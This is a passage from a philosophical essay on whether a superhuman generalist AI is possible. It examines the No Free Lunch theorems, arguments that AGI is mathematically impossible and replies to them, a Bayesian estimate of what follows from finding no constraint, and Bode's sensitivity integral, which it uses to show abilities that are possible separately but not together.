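Hoel, like many others, also appeals to mathematics. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied algorithms that search for the best point in an unknown landscape by checking one location at a time. A problem, *f*, assigns one of finitely many values to each of finitely many locations. An algorithm, *a*, checks *m* different locations and obtains a list of values, *d*. Wolpert and Macready proved that for any two algorithms

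Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where both sums run over every possible problem. Over all problems together, each list of values turns up equally often whichever algorithm does the searching, so all algorithms have the same average performance. An algorithm that always climbs is as good at finding low ground as one that always descends. The reason is that when every landscape counts equally, the places already checked give no information about the rest, and no unchecked location is a better bet than any other.

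The theorem compares two algorithms after the same number of checks, and Wolpert and Macready exclude measures such as elapsed time. A machine that checks a million locations in the time a person checks one will usually find a better location, and the theorem does not rule this out.

A second version of the theorem deals with *supervised learning*, in which a learner sees some examples with their correct labels and has to guess the labels of new ones. The smallest case has two inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, so there are four possible labellings. A learner sees the first label and has to guess the second. One learner guesses that the two labels are the same, and another guesses that they differ.

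| First label (seen) | Second label (hidden) | Guess "same" | Guess "opposite" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Each learner is right in two of the four cases, and no other rule can do better or worse. Whatever a learner guesses after seeing a 0, it is right in exactly one of the two labellings that begin with 0, and the same is true after a 1.

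*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the general result. If all labellings are equally likely, every learner's expected error on unseen inputs is (|Y| − 1)/|Y|, where |Y| is the number of possible labels. This is 50% for two labels, as in the table, and 90% for ten.

Over all labellings, a specialist scores exactly one half, just as a generalist does, so these theorems don't show that specialists beat generalists, though people often take them to. As a reader replied to Hoel on The Intrinsic Perspective, humans still outdo lizards at all sorts of practical problems, whatever the theorems imply about averages. If the theorems ruled out a machine that is better than humans across the board, they would also rule out this human advantage over lizards.

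Hoel sees part of the difficulty and says he doesn't want to rely directly on the theorems, because they cover every possible problem without weighing how likely each one is. He proposes a broader "No Free Lunch principle" for evolution, intelligence and engineering, with the theorems as one concrete example. But the principle needs its own evidence, and most of what he gives is the comparison with organisms.

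### A world with patterns in it

Lattimore and Hutter object to counting all labellings equally. They write that even if the sky has been blue for the last thousand years, a uniform assumption about its colour makes green as likely as blue tomorrow. In the two-input case, suppose that labels usually repeat, so that the labellings 00 and 11 together have a probability of 90%. This pattern makes the learner that guesses "same" right 90% of the time and the one that guesses "opposite" right 10% of the time.

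Lattimore and Hutter assume a very general kind of pattern by giving simple labellings more weight than complex ones. They measure complexity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a string of symbols. A million 1s in a row has a short program, but a record of a million coin tosses probably needs one about a million bits long. Lattimore and Hutter prove that some learner has an expected error below one half under this weighting. They call this proposition "extremely weak", since it doesn't establish how far below one half the error falls. Some of the learners they describe would also need unlimited computation. But the proposition shows that a free lunch can exist even if nobody specifies in advance which kind of pattern the world contains.

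Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) give practical evidence in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Almost every string is nearly incompressible. By the bound they quote, at most one in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself, so averaging over all labellings means averaging almost entirely over noise. By contrast, they compressed the labels of many real datasets with trained neural networks. They also took tables of data on, for example, airline delays and clicks on web links, rearranged them as images, and gave them to networks designed for pictures. The networks still favoured the correct labels over random ones, although the tables had no spatial structure. Even untrained language models, with random settings, favoured simple sequences.

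These experiments suggest that very different subjects share a kind of simplicity that one learning method can exploit. Goldblum and colleagues note that engineers once built separate kinds of program for language, images and tables, but now use the same kind of network for all three. However, a method that can learn any one of these subjects may not produce a single system that excels at all of them. The experiments are evidence against the claim that each subject needs its own kind of learner, but they don't show how much one system of fixed size can learn.

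Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search algorithms perform equally well across a finite set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling the values of any problem among its locations always produces another problem in the set. Real landscapes don't meet this condition, because neighbouring points have similar heights, and shuffling those heights would produce a field of random spikes unlike any real terrain. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the classes of problem people face in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that the theorems no longer hold for functions of a real number, except in a few extreme cases.

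Wolpert doesn't think any of this refutes him. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he explains that the uniform average is a mathematical tool, not a claim that all problems are equally likely. An algorithm does well when it is "aligned" with the problems it meets. He says that work like Lattimore and Hutter's assumes simple problems are more likely, which is consistent with the theorems. He adds that showing some problems are more likely than others isn't enough to show that an algorithm will do well, because the distribution also has to suit the algorithm.

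He is right about the mathematics, and his point matters to anyone who wants to justify learning from experience without assuming anything, a problem David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. But a superhuman generalist doesn't need that justification. It needs the world to have patterns that suit it, and people rely on the same luck. The theorems do require its successes to be offset by failures elsewhere, but those failures can be on random noise, which no one will need it to predict.

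### Specialists with a fixed budget

A newer version of the case puts more weight on limited resources. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that even human intelligence is not general. They argue that people excel at what their ancestors needed and cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, because a program that plays far better is not very hard to write.

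Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would act well in every computable environment. A general one could *learn* anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data, and they hold that human brains can do this. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides can be right, since Hassabis and Musk are describing a brain with ideal resources, while Goldfeder and colleagues are describing one with real resources. A superhuman generalist would only need to beat people at the problems people can handle, which requires neither kind of generality.

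Goldfeder and colleagues then argue from finite energy. If a system spreads its energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few will do better. They predict that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will not match a specialist at either. Some of their evidence comes from cases where training on one task harms performance on another.

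The energy argument works against a system that must do everything conceivable. But humans work in a finite number of domains, so a system that covers them all can still give each one some energy. If a generalist divides its energy equally among a thousand unrelated domains, each gets a thousandth. The generalist loses to a specialist with the same total budget, but it beats people wherever a thousandth is enough to do so. Domains also overlap. A system that learns to read for law doesn't have to learn again for medicine, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when they share structure.

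They also allow an exception that considerably weakens the prediction. The protein-and-laundry machine might match the specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each task to a dedicated part of itself. This is the previous section's dispatcher inside one machine. The goal they propose for the field is a system "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". If it kept each skill as it learned the next, it would be a superhuman generalist. So even these advocates of specialisation seem to doubt only that such a system would be the best use of a fixed budget.

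### Whether humans are near the front

Trade-offs force a choice only on the Pareto front, and humans could be a long way inside it. The reader who brought up lizards on The Intrinsic Perspective makes this the main objection to Hoel. The reader adds that the speed of light limits all machines, yet they can still be very fast by human standards. According to a later comment, there may be no best intelligence, only a large class of comparable ones with different strengths, but that whole class may be far more intelligent than we are.

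Hoel answers that neither fitness nor intelligence has a highest peak. This is compatible with both of the reader's claims, since a mountain range can tower over a village without having a single highest summit. Hoel also compares his critics to someone who promises a tool that does everything, and who straps a corkscrew to a sledgehammer to show that it can both break walls and open wine. Nobody wants that tool, and Hoel thinks the idea is just as mistaken when the combining is done in software.

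Critics of this argument point out that a computer is already a general tool. None of its circuits is specific to chess, but it can run a chess program and then stop. Similarly, a phone has replaced the pocket calculator, the street map and the alarm clock, and it is hardly heavier for doing all three jobs, because one processor and one screen serve them in turn. The comparison with the sledgehammer has little force when skills can be used one at a time, but it has some when a problem needs many skills at once, because a program that is not running contributes nothing.

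In the same exchange, Hoel distinguishes "superhuman intelligence" from superintelligence. He says Einstein was superhuman compared with many people. The superintelligence he rejects is an "omniscience genie" that improves itself without end. His 2017 essay on The Intrinsic Perspective pointed out that no simple game-playing program did well across a range of games, and that it was hard to get a network trained on one task to do another. In a later note at the foot of the essay, he accepts that single agents can do very well at multiple tasks without switching between modules in the way he had described, and he expects to see AI with human-equivalent generality in his lifetime. He keeps the broad No Free Lunch principle and still thinks true superintelligence is impossible, but he has given up much of his basis for denying that a superhuman generalist is possible.

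*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to both Kelly and Hoel, concedes that no agent can solve every conceivable problem or optimise everything. It then argues from their own principle that if every ability comes at the expense of others, an agent can get more of what it wants by giving up what it doesn't need. A brain devotes much of its resources to things that only an organism needs, such as keeping cells alive, coping with disease and managing life among other people. Evolution often rewarded being likeable over being right, because a person could freeload off the intelligence of others. A machine can drop all of this and use the freed resources to predict and influence the world.

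This is the best answer to the claim that every mind faces the same trade-offs as humans, but dropping an ability helps only if that frees something the wanted abilities can use. A superhuman generalist also cannot drop much social intelligence, because it has to negotiate better than the best diplomats. It may not need to crave status, but it has to understand that craving in others.

The essay also disputes the idea that mental abilities work like sliders, so that pushing one up pulls others down. It observes that abilities rise and fall together among most people, and that some *savants*, people with one extraordinary ability, function well in general. These savants count against the view that brilliance always comes at the expense of other abilities. But the correlation between people's abilities doesn't show that there are no trade-offs within a brain. In the earlier example, the animal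 with 20 units of food did better at both breeding and repair, although each animal faced a trade-off between them. In the same way, people with healthier or larger brains could do better at everything while each brain still had to divide what it had. The correlation does show that one mind can be ahead of another on many abilities at once, which is all that a superhuman generalist requires.

Finally, the essay suggests that a machine might make many trade-offs temporary. If good memory interferes with creativity, a person is stuck with the balance she has, but a machine could turn one process down while it used the other. Nobody has shown how far this can go, and the machine would need to judge which process suits the problem. Even so, being able to adjust the balance for each task would be a real difference between such a machine and a person.

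### No learner for every conceivable task

The no-free-lunch theorems do rule out a perfect agent, and this doesn't depend on counting all worlds equally. Goldblum and colleagues describe a version, due to Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, in which every learner has some task on which it will probably do badly while another learner gets everything right. In the table, for example, the learner that guesses "same" fails whenever the labels differ, while the learner that guesses "opposite" succeeds. No learner succeeds on all four labellings, even though success is possible on each. A perfect agent would have to perform every task as well as the task allows, so no learner can be one.

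More intelligence would not help, because the label that the learner sees is the same whether the hidden one is 0 or 1. More resources would help only by letting the learner see the hidden label, and then it would no longer be guessing. Every learner ties over all conceivable labellings, so there is no best possible agent for given resources until someone specifies which tasks count and how much each one counts.

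## The case that machines cannot reach even human-level generality

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people do, about as well as they do. A superhuman generalist would have to do at least that much, so if AGI is impossible, the argument from the absence of constraints fails for machines, whether or not there are trade-offs. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is mathematically impossible, a claim they first defended at book length in 2022.

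They reason that a computer can only execute algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a *complex system*, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. The parts of such a system affect one another, its behaviour depends on context, and even the range of states it could be in keeps changing. Mathematics can model it only partially and for limited purposes, so no program can reproduce what it does. Faster computers would not help, because they would still lack a model to run.

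### A gamble that grows on average and ruins most players

The formal part of the argument concerns *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic when the average over one long run equals the average over many cases at a single moment. Rolling a die is ergodic because one person who rolls it thousands of times averages about 3.5, and so do thousands of people who each roll once. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages differ, or the average over time never settles on a value.

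Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from Ole Peters's work on economics. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so wealth averaged over all possible outcomes grows by 5% a round. But a player who has as many good rounds as bad ones loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) is about 0.949. If everyone starts with £100, the average after 100 rounds is about £13,150, but the typical player, with 50 good rounds and 50 bad, has 52p. A few very large winners pull up the average, while most players lose nearly all their money.

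This matters for machine learning because a learning program picks the settings that make the fewest errors on its training examples, and its builders rely on later cases coming from the same source. Landgrebe and Smith argue that if the process that produces the data is non-ergodic, the cases a system meets in use will differ from those it trained on, so good performance in training does not guarantee good performance in use. They think this is always true of human behaviour and the world people act in.

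But the gamble is easy to model, since a coin and two multipliers describe it completely. Non-ergodicity alone therefore doesn't make a process impossible to model mathematically. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, where they see no regular, recurrent patterns to model. Their argument then depends on this claim about complex systems, which looks too strong for human behaviour, since people greet each other, queue and keep appointments in much the same way every day. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't mean that a system will fail. Someone who learned to drive in France has no guarantee of being able to drive in Spain, but usually can.

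### Simulating a brain

The usual objection to Landgrebe and Smith is that a brain is a physical thing and computers can simulate physical things. The strongest form of this objection uses the *Church-Turing-Deutsch principle*. The original Church-Turing thesis, from the 1930s, holds that a simple idealised computer, the Turing machine, can compute whatever a person could work out by following rules mechanically. In 1985 Deutsch extended the idea to physics, proposing that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. An ordinary computer cannot do this exactly for quantum systems, so he introduced the universal quantum computer, which can. If he is right and the brain is a finite physical system, some computer could do whatever a brain does.

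Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, and that the models of modern physics are too incomplete to support it. As materialists, they can't answer that the mind is non-physical. Nobody has proved the principle, but it may still be correct, and the lack of a proof only weakens one argument that AGI is possible.

Landgrebe and Smith also point out that the principle covers simulation only given the right equations and starting state. They argue that nobody could obtain these for the roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles of a brain and the surroundings with which it exchanges energy. They are probably right, but they concede a lot by accepting that such a simulation could still be possible in principle. Although they call AGI mathematically impossible, this obstacle limits what is feasible to engineer, not what is physically possible.

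Finally, they argue that even a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single course of events in a non-ergodic world, and could not forecast that world. But each person lives through a single course of events in a world that nobody can forecast. A coup might surprise a simulated diplomat who reacted to the news just as the original would, but it would surprise the original too.

A weaker objection relies on theorems that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that these theorems assume a fixed function to approximate and don't show that training will ever find the right settings. The theorems therefore don't guarantee AGI, but an opponent of the impossibility claim doesn't need a guarantee.

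### Whether a capable agent needs a complete model

The figure of 10²⁶ particles matters only if a builder has to copy a brain, which Rapaport (2023) denies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a critique of Landgrebe and Smith's book. He distinguishes *emulating* a process, or reproducing how it works inside, from *simulating* it, or producing only the same outputs for the same inputs. For example, two programs can sort a list by different methods and produce the same result. Rapaport thinks most AI researchers want only the outputs, and he quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly without understanding feathers. Natural selection also produced brains without a model of anything.

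Landgrebe and Smith count a trained network as a model too, an implicit one that no human wrote down, so the dispute is about how good such models can become. In a passage of their book that Rapaport quotes, they hold that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail, because its results deviate exponentially from reality. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare a machine's partial emulation of a human being to a weather forecast. The comparison works against them, because although errors in a forecast do grow quickly, forecasters correct for this by taking new measurements and running the model again. Even a partial forecast predicts tomorrow's weather better than a person looking out of the window.

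Rapaport's other main point is that people face the same unpredictable world and cope with incomplete models of it. He suggests that they have to, because a complete model would be too unwieldy to act on. In their latest paper, Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. That overstates what people can do, since a diplomat draws on decades of preparation and a far longer evolutionary history. More importantly, if a brain can respond adequately without an exact forecast, then intelligence doesn't require exact forecasts, and it is unclear why a machine should need them.

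They also hold machines to a higher standard than people meet. For driverless cars, they ask for the kind of reliability that only mathematical proof provides. Rapaport would instead compare the number of serious accidents with that of human drivers.

Rapaport also objects to the word "impossible". Computer scientists have proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof for complex systems. They show at most that no *known* mathematics can model these systems fully, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as authorities for the view that the necessary revolution in mathematics will not come. They infer that no method exists because none is known, much as premise 2 infers that no constraint exists because none is known. Rapaport himself denies that language models understand anything,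 and he expects AGI to need other techniques as well.

### Benchmarks and contamination

Landgrebe and Smith reject the common view that the abilities of current systems already refute the impossibility claim. They argue that the usual evidence, rising scores on standard tests, is unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems from real software projects. The best systems scored near 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these scores. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, a strong sign that test answers had got into the training data, a problem known as *contamination*.

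Leading models scored only about 23% at release on SWE-bench Pro, which uses code that had not been public. Landgrebe and Smith warn that its tasks are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the drop. The flawed problems in the audit also partly support the other side, because some of the tests rejected correct solutions and so made models look worse than they are.

Other kinds of test also have problems. When researchers hid incorrect options from multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess the missing options, which is hard to explain unless the models had been trained on the test. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tried many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see all this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure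 stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

They say plainly that the audits are no evidence against the possibility of AGI, since bad tests don't show that an ability is absent. But they also predict that machines will fail because machines cannot "cope with token sequences that are absent from their training material", where a token is a small chunk of text. The 23% already counts against this prediction, because a model that could only repeat its training data would score close to zero on unfamiliar private code.

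Solutions to open problems are stronger evidence against the prediction that machines can't handle anything new, because no answer existed that could have leaked into the training data. In 2023, FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to write programs, was applied to the puzzle of choosing as many points as possible from a certain grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496. Anyone with a computer can confirm the result by checking every triple. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a puzzle with fixed rules is not a complex system, so machines can be expected to do well at it. That is a reasonable defence of their main thesis, but they would have to give up the prediction.

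### Whether anyone could find the right program

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a different argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, but deny that anyone can find the right program in a realistic time. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about human behaviour and can use any machine-learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D*, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Her task, which they call *AI-by-Learning*, is to find a program of limited length that behaves approximately as people do.

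They set the standard for "approximately" very low. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ the set of those a person might show in situation *s*. A program *A* passes if

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*),

where *n* is the length of the description of a situation. The fraction is the chance of hitting on a suitable behaviour at random, and ε(*n*) is a small margin that may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of *n*. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours are suitable, random choice succeeds 1% of the time. With *n* = 100 and a margin of 1/*n*², the program has to succeed 1.01% of the time. Dr Ingenia doesn't even have to find such a program on every attempt, as long as her chance of finding one is not negligible.

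Van Rooij and colleagues argue that no method can do this in *polynomial time*, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. When *n* is 1,000, *n*² is a million, while 2ⁿ, which grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, has 302 digits.

The proof works by contradiction, using a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. A result by Shuichi Hirahara implies that no fast method can tell which is true, given standard assumptions in computer science. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. The solver could give it the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, then test the program it produced on fresh strings. If the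 program beat guessing, a perfect predictor must exist, and if repeated attempts all failed, there probably isn't one. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that differs from people in a vast number of situations. They say the same of single broad abilities, such as language and reasoning. They add that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because assembling the pieces would be intractable.

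Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the flaw lies in the distribution *D*. In the informal argument, *D* describes human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including the labelled strings of Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. The proof therefore shows that no fast method learns *every* such distribution, which computer scientists already knew. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard ones. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure; for instance, a person's chess moves obey the rules of chess.

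Guerzhoy supports this with a reductio. The proof does not depend on the examples being human behaviour, so it would also imply that learning to classify the photographs in the well-known ImageNet collection is intractable. Neural networks learned to do this years ago. The proof would even imply that it is intractable to learn whether an image is darker or lighter than medium grey.

This objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower limit on the real difficulty because they gave Dr Ingenia better data than any real engineer has. But they also gave her a harder task than a real engineer's, since her method has to work on every distribution. The no-free-lunch theorems are similarly broad, covering all conceivable problems, while the real world has patterns.

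Someone might repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. For example, people can follow complicated procedures with pen and paper, and some procedures scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody could learn them from inputs and outputs alone. Guerzhoy answers that the written steps might make learning easier, and that leaving them out of the data might make the problem artificial. No human or machine can predict a message encrypted with a secret random key. He claims only that nobody has proved AGI unlearnable, not that he has proved it learnable.

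Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from the history of life. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced organisms with human-level language. If producing them is intractable, then either an exponentially unlikely event happened here, or computer scientists are wrong to assume that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved quickly. He would sooner doubt the assumption than accept the unlikely event. This argument is less convincing than his objection to the proof. Intractability describes how difficulty grows as a problem gets larger, and evolution had to solve the problem at only one size. An unlikely event would also look inevitable to the creatures it produced, a concern Shulman and Bostrom raise about judging how easily intelligence evolves.

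### What the arguments would rule out

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that nobody can model human dialogue mathematically, so no program can emulate it, and that AGI requires such emulation. If they were right, no program could match people across the open-ended human world, and a superhuman generalist that runs on a computer would be impossible. But it is hard to define the limit in a way that allows for what current models already do. Today's language models hold long conversations on almost any subject, so if "emulate" means conversing well, the argument rules out something that exists. If it means reproducing human dialogue perfectly, current models may fail, but a machine can negotiate a treaty without meeting that standard.

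The 2026 paper avoids the contradiction by treating language models as partial models of a complex system, but it sets no limit on how good a partial model can become. Its most specific claim about what machines can't do concerns practical intelligence, the skill people use unconsciously. Landgrebe and Smith think no training data for this skill could ever exist, but it is not obvious why a robot couldn't collect such data by trial and error.

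Even if the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues applied to human behaviour, it would only rule out learning to copy people, which is the task in AI-by-Learning. A superhuman generalist doesn't have to behave as a person would. A chess program, for example, can learn from wins and losses, and its best moves may be ones that no human would play.

Their argument rules out too much when they apply it to existing systems. They hold that these systems fail even the theorem's low standard. A typed reply of 20 characters, using 26 letters and a space, could be any of about 4 × 10²⁸ strings. Even if a billion of them were sensible answers to a given question, random typing would produce one only about once in 4 × 10¹⁹ attempts, and language models produce sensible answers more often than that.

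## What follows from finding no constraint

Neither trade-offs between abilities nor the complexity of human behaviour has so far ruled out a superhuman generalist. This shows only that no constraint is known, and one may still exist. A defender of the numbered argument might reply that whatever no constraint forbids is possible. That is true by definition, but it settles the matter only if no constraint exists.

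The philosopher Peter van Inwagen illustrates the difference in a 1998 paper that *Pseudo-possibility* (2006) quotes. He imagines an infallible atlas that marks many islands as uninhabitable and none as inhabitable, and whose makers don't claim to have marked every uninhabitable one. We could call the unmarked islands "cartographically inhabitable", but being unmarked is not a way of being inhabitable. Similarly, he says, a thing doesn't become possible in any sense just because some method fails to prove it impossible.

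A settler could still use a blank in the atlas if she knew how thorough the mapmakers were. An unmarked island is a good bet if they inspected 95 islands in every 100, but she learns little from the blank if they inspected only 30.

### How much a failed search is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a number on this. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks, that a superhuman generalist is possible. Let *d* be the chance that people would have noticed a constraint by now if there were one. Assume also that nobody "finds" a constraint that isn't there. Then

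P(possible | none found) = *p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)].

Suppose 100 of 200 cases like this one have a constraint. If *d* is 30%, people notice 30 of the constraints and miss 70. They therefore find no constraint in 170 cases, and 100 of those, or about 59%, have none. If *d* is 95%, they miss only five constraints, so they find none in 105 cases, and 100 of those, or about 95%, have none.

| Probability before looking | After finding nothing, *d* = 30% | After finding nothing, *d* = 95% |
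|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 69% |
| 50% | 59% | 95% |
| 90% | 93% | 99% |

Even odds are only a convenient starting point. Someone impressed by Bostrom's point that humans are probably the least intelligent species able to build a civilisation will start higher, and someone impressed by Hoel's comparison with organisms will start lower. A weak search for constraints that finds none will change either estimate only slightly.

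The right value of *d* depends on the kind of constraint. Physicists have tested the behaviour of ordinary matter for centuries, and if some simple law prevented machines from calculating faster or more accurately than people, engineers would have run into it long ago. For constraints like that, a *d* of 95% seems fair. A trade-off that matters only above the human level is much easier to miss, because engineers can observe it only in systems that are superhuman at several things, and they have not had such systems for long.

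No accepted theory predicts the trade-off in advance, either. In a 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School's site, Deutsch wrote that nobody was close to knowing how brains achieve what they do. Engineers have built far more capable systems since then, but a system can work well without anyone understanding which abilities can be combined with a given amount of resources.

Suppose a constraint that makes a superhuman generalist impossible is equally likely to be of either kind, and that people would have noticed 95% of the first kind and 10% of the second. In the 200 imagined cases, people miss 2.5 constraints of the first kind and 45 of the second. The probability that a superhuman generalist is possible rises from 50% to about 68%, and nearly all the remaining doubt concerns trade-offs that would be hard to notice. Another century of physics would remove little of that doubt. Researchers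 would remove much more of it by building systems with several superhuman abilities and measuring whether those abilities interfere with each other.

A probability near 30% therefore seems more accurate than 95% for the claim that one system can have all the abilities together. This estimate is a judgement and should change as engineers test more general systems.

### Possible separately, impossible together

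Even if each ability is possible on its own, it does not follow that one AI could have them all, however many resources it had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007) mentions a dress that is red and green all over at the same time. A dress can be either colour all over, but it cannot be both at once. That conflict is obvious, but others take a theorem to find, and one of the best examples comes from control engineering.

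A *feedback system* measures its own output and corrects it, as a thermostat or an autopilot does. Gusts push an aircraft about at many frequencies, some slow and some fast. For each frequency ω, the *sensitivity* |S(jω)| is the size of the disturbance with the feedback switched on, divided by its size with the feedback off. (The j is the square root of −1, which engineers use to keep track of timing.) A sensitivity of 0.5 means that the feedback halves the disturbance, and a sensitivity of 2 means that it doubles it. The engineer Hendrik Bode found a law that these values obey, which Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, writes as

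∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π Σ Re(*p*ᵢ).

Each *p*ᵢ on the right is an *unstable pole*, which represents one way the system would run away without correction, and its real part Re(*p*ᵢ) measures how fast. The logarithm is negative wherever the feedback suppresses disturbances and positive wherever it amplifies them. If the system is stable by itself, the right-hand side is zero, so suppression and amplification must cancel exactly, while in an unstable system amplification must outweigh suppression.

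For example, suppose feedback in a stable system halves every disturbance between 0 and 10 radians per second. (A radian per second is about a sixth of a cycle per second.) This contributes 10 × ln 0.5, or about −6.9, to the integral. To bring the total back to zero, the feedback must double every disturbance over the next 10 radians per second. If it can spread the amplification evenly over the next 30 instead, it must make each disturbance there 26% larger. No controller can suppress disturbances at every frequency, even though an engineer can design one to suppress them at any chosen frequency.

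The law covers a broad class of systems, but only if the system is linear, has one input and one output, has properties that don't change over time, and is stable with the feedback in place. The response around the loop must also fall at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies. *Lecture 16* (Frazzoli, 2011) shows that if the response falls only as fast as 1/ω, the total is lower by a fixed amount, and suppression can outweigh amplification.

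In theory, an engineer could also spread the amplification so thinly over an infinite range of frequencies that it would be negligible. This fails in practice, as Stein (2003) explains in *Respect the Unstable*, the printed version of a 1989 lecture, because real hardware responds accurately only up to a certain frequency. Stein calls this range the *available bandwidth*, and practically all the amplification has to fit within it. He compares a control engineer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt around but never gets rid of any.

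Bode's integral shows that engineers may be able to achieve each part of a combination without being able to achieve the whole, though it has no direct bearing on intelligence, and nobody has proved a similar law for mathematical proof and negotiation. The Darwinian demon may be another such combination, in biology. The composition principle in *Constructor theory of time*, by which possible tasks combine into possible tasks, doesn't seem to help the argument from the absence of constraints, because here the same hardware loop has to suppress both slow gusts and fast ones.

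### Constraints that people noticed late

Stein's main example is the X-29, an experimental 1980s aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers made it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds for efficiency, which made it severely unstable at lower speeds. Stein says flying it by hand would have been like balancing a one-foot stick. Several teams tried and failed to design a controller that met the usual military safety margins.

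A short calculation would have told them why. Stein puts the unstable pole at 6 radians per second and the available bandwidth at 40, and the designers wanted good performance up to 3. For a simplified sensitivity curve, Grauer gives the smallest possible peak as

exp[(π × 6 + 3)/40] ≈ 1.73.

So a controller of that kind must amplify some disturbances by at least 73%, more than the standard allowed. The X-29 flew only because the authorities relaxed the requirements. Grauer quotes Stein recalling that the teams "argued for years" about what one or another of them was doing wrong.

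Grauer confirms Stein's general point but disputes how he arrived at a bandwidth of 40. For instance, Stein attributed the limit mainly to airframe bending, but NASA documents put the first bending frequencies at about 70. The smallest peak depends heavily on the available bandwidth. At 80, it would be about 1.31, an amplification of 31%. Like the trade-offs in the earlier sections, this one becomes milder when more of the limiting resource is available.

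The story also bears on *d*. Bode's result was decades old, and the teams were professionals working on the kind of system it covers. But Stein says that during his education in the 1960s he came across the integral for stable systems only once, in an optional reading, and that he did not meet the version for unstable systems until 1983. A constraint can be in print for decades and still be unknown to the people whose work it limits. So when someone reports that no known constraint prevents a superhuman generalist, her report covers only the constraints that she and her colleagues have thought of.

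In the thirteenth century Villard de Honnecourt drew a perpetual motion machine, a wheel with swinging mallets that was supposed to turn by itself, and inventors tried similar designs for hundreds of years. Physicists did not establish the conservation of energy, which rules out such machines, until the 1840s. A medieval inventor could truthfully have said that no known fact ruled out his wheel, but it was still impossible. Here too, the parts were possible separately but not together. Falling weights can turn a wheel, and a turning wheel can lift weights, but no wheel can lift its own weights back to where they started and have energy left over.

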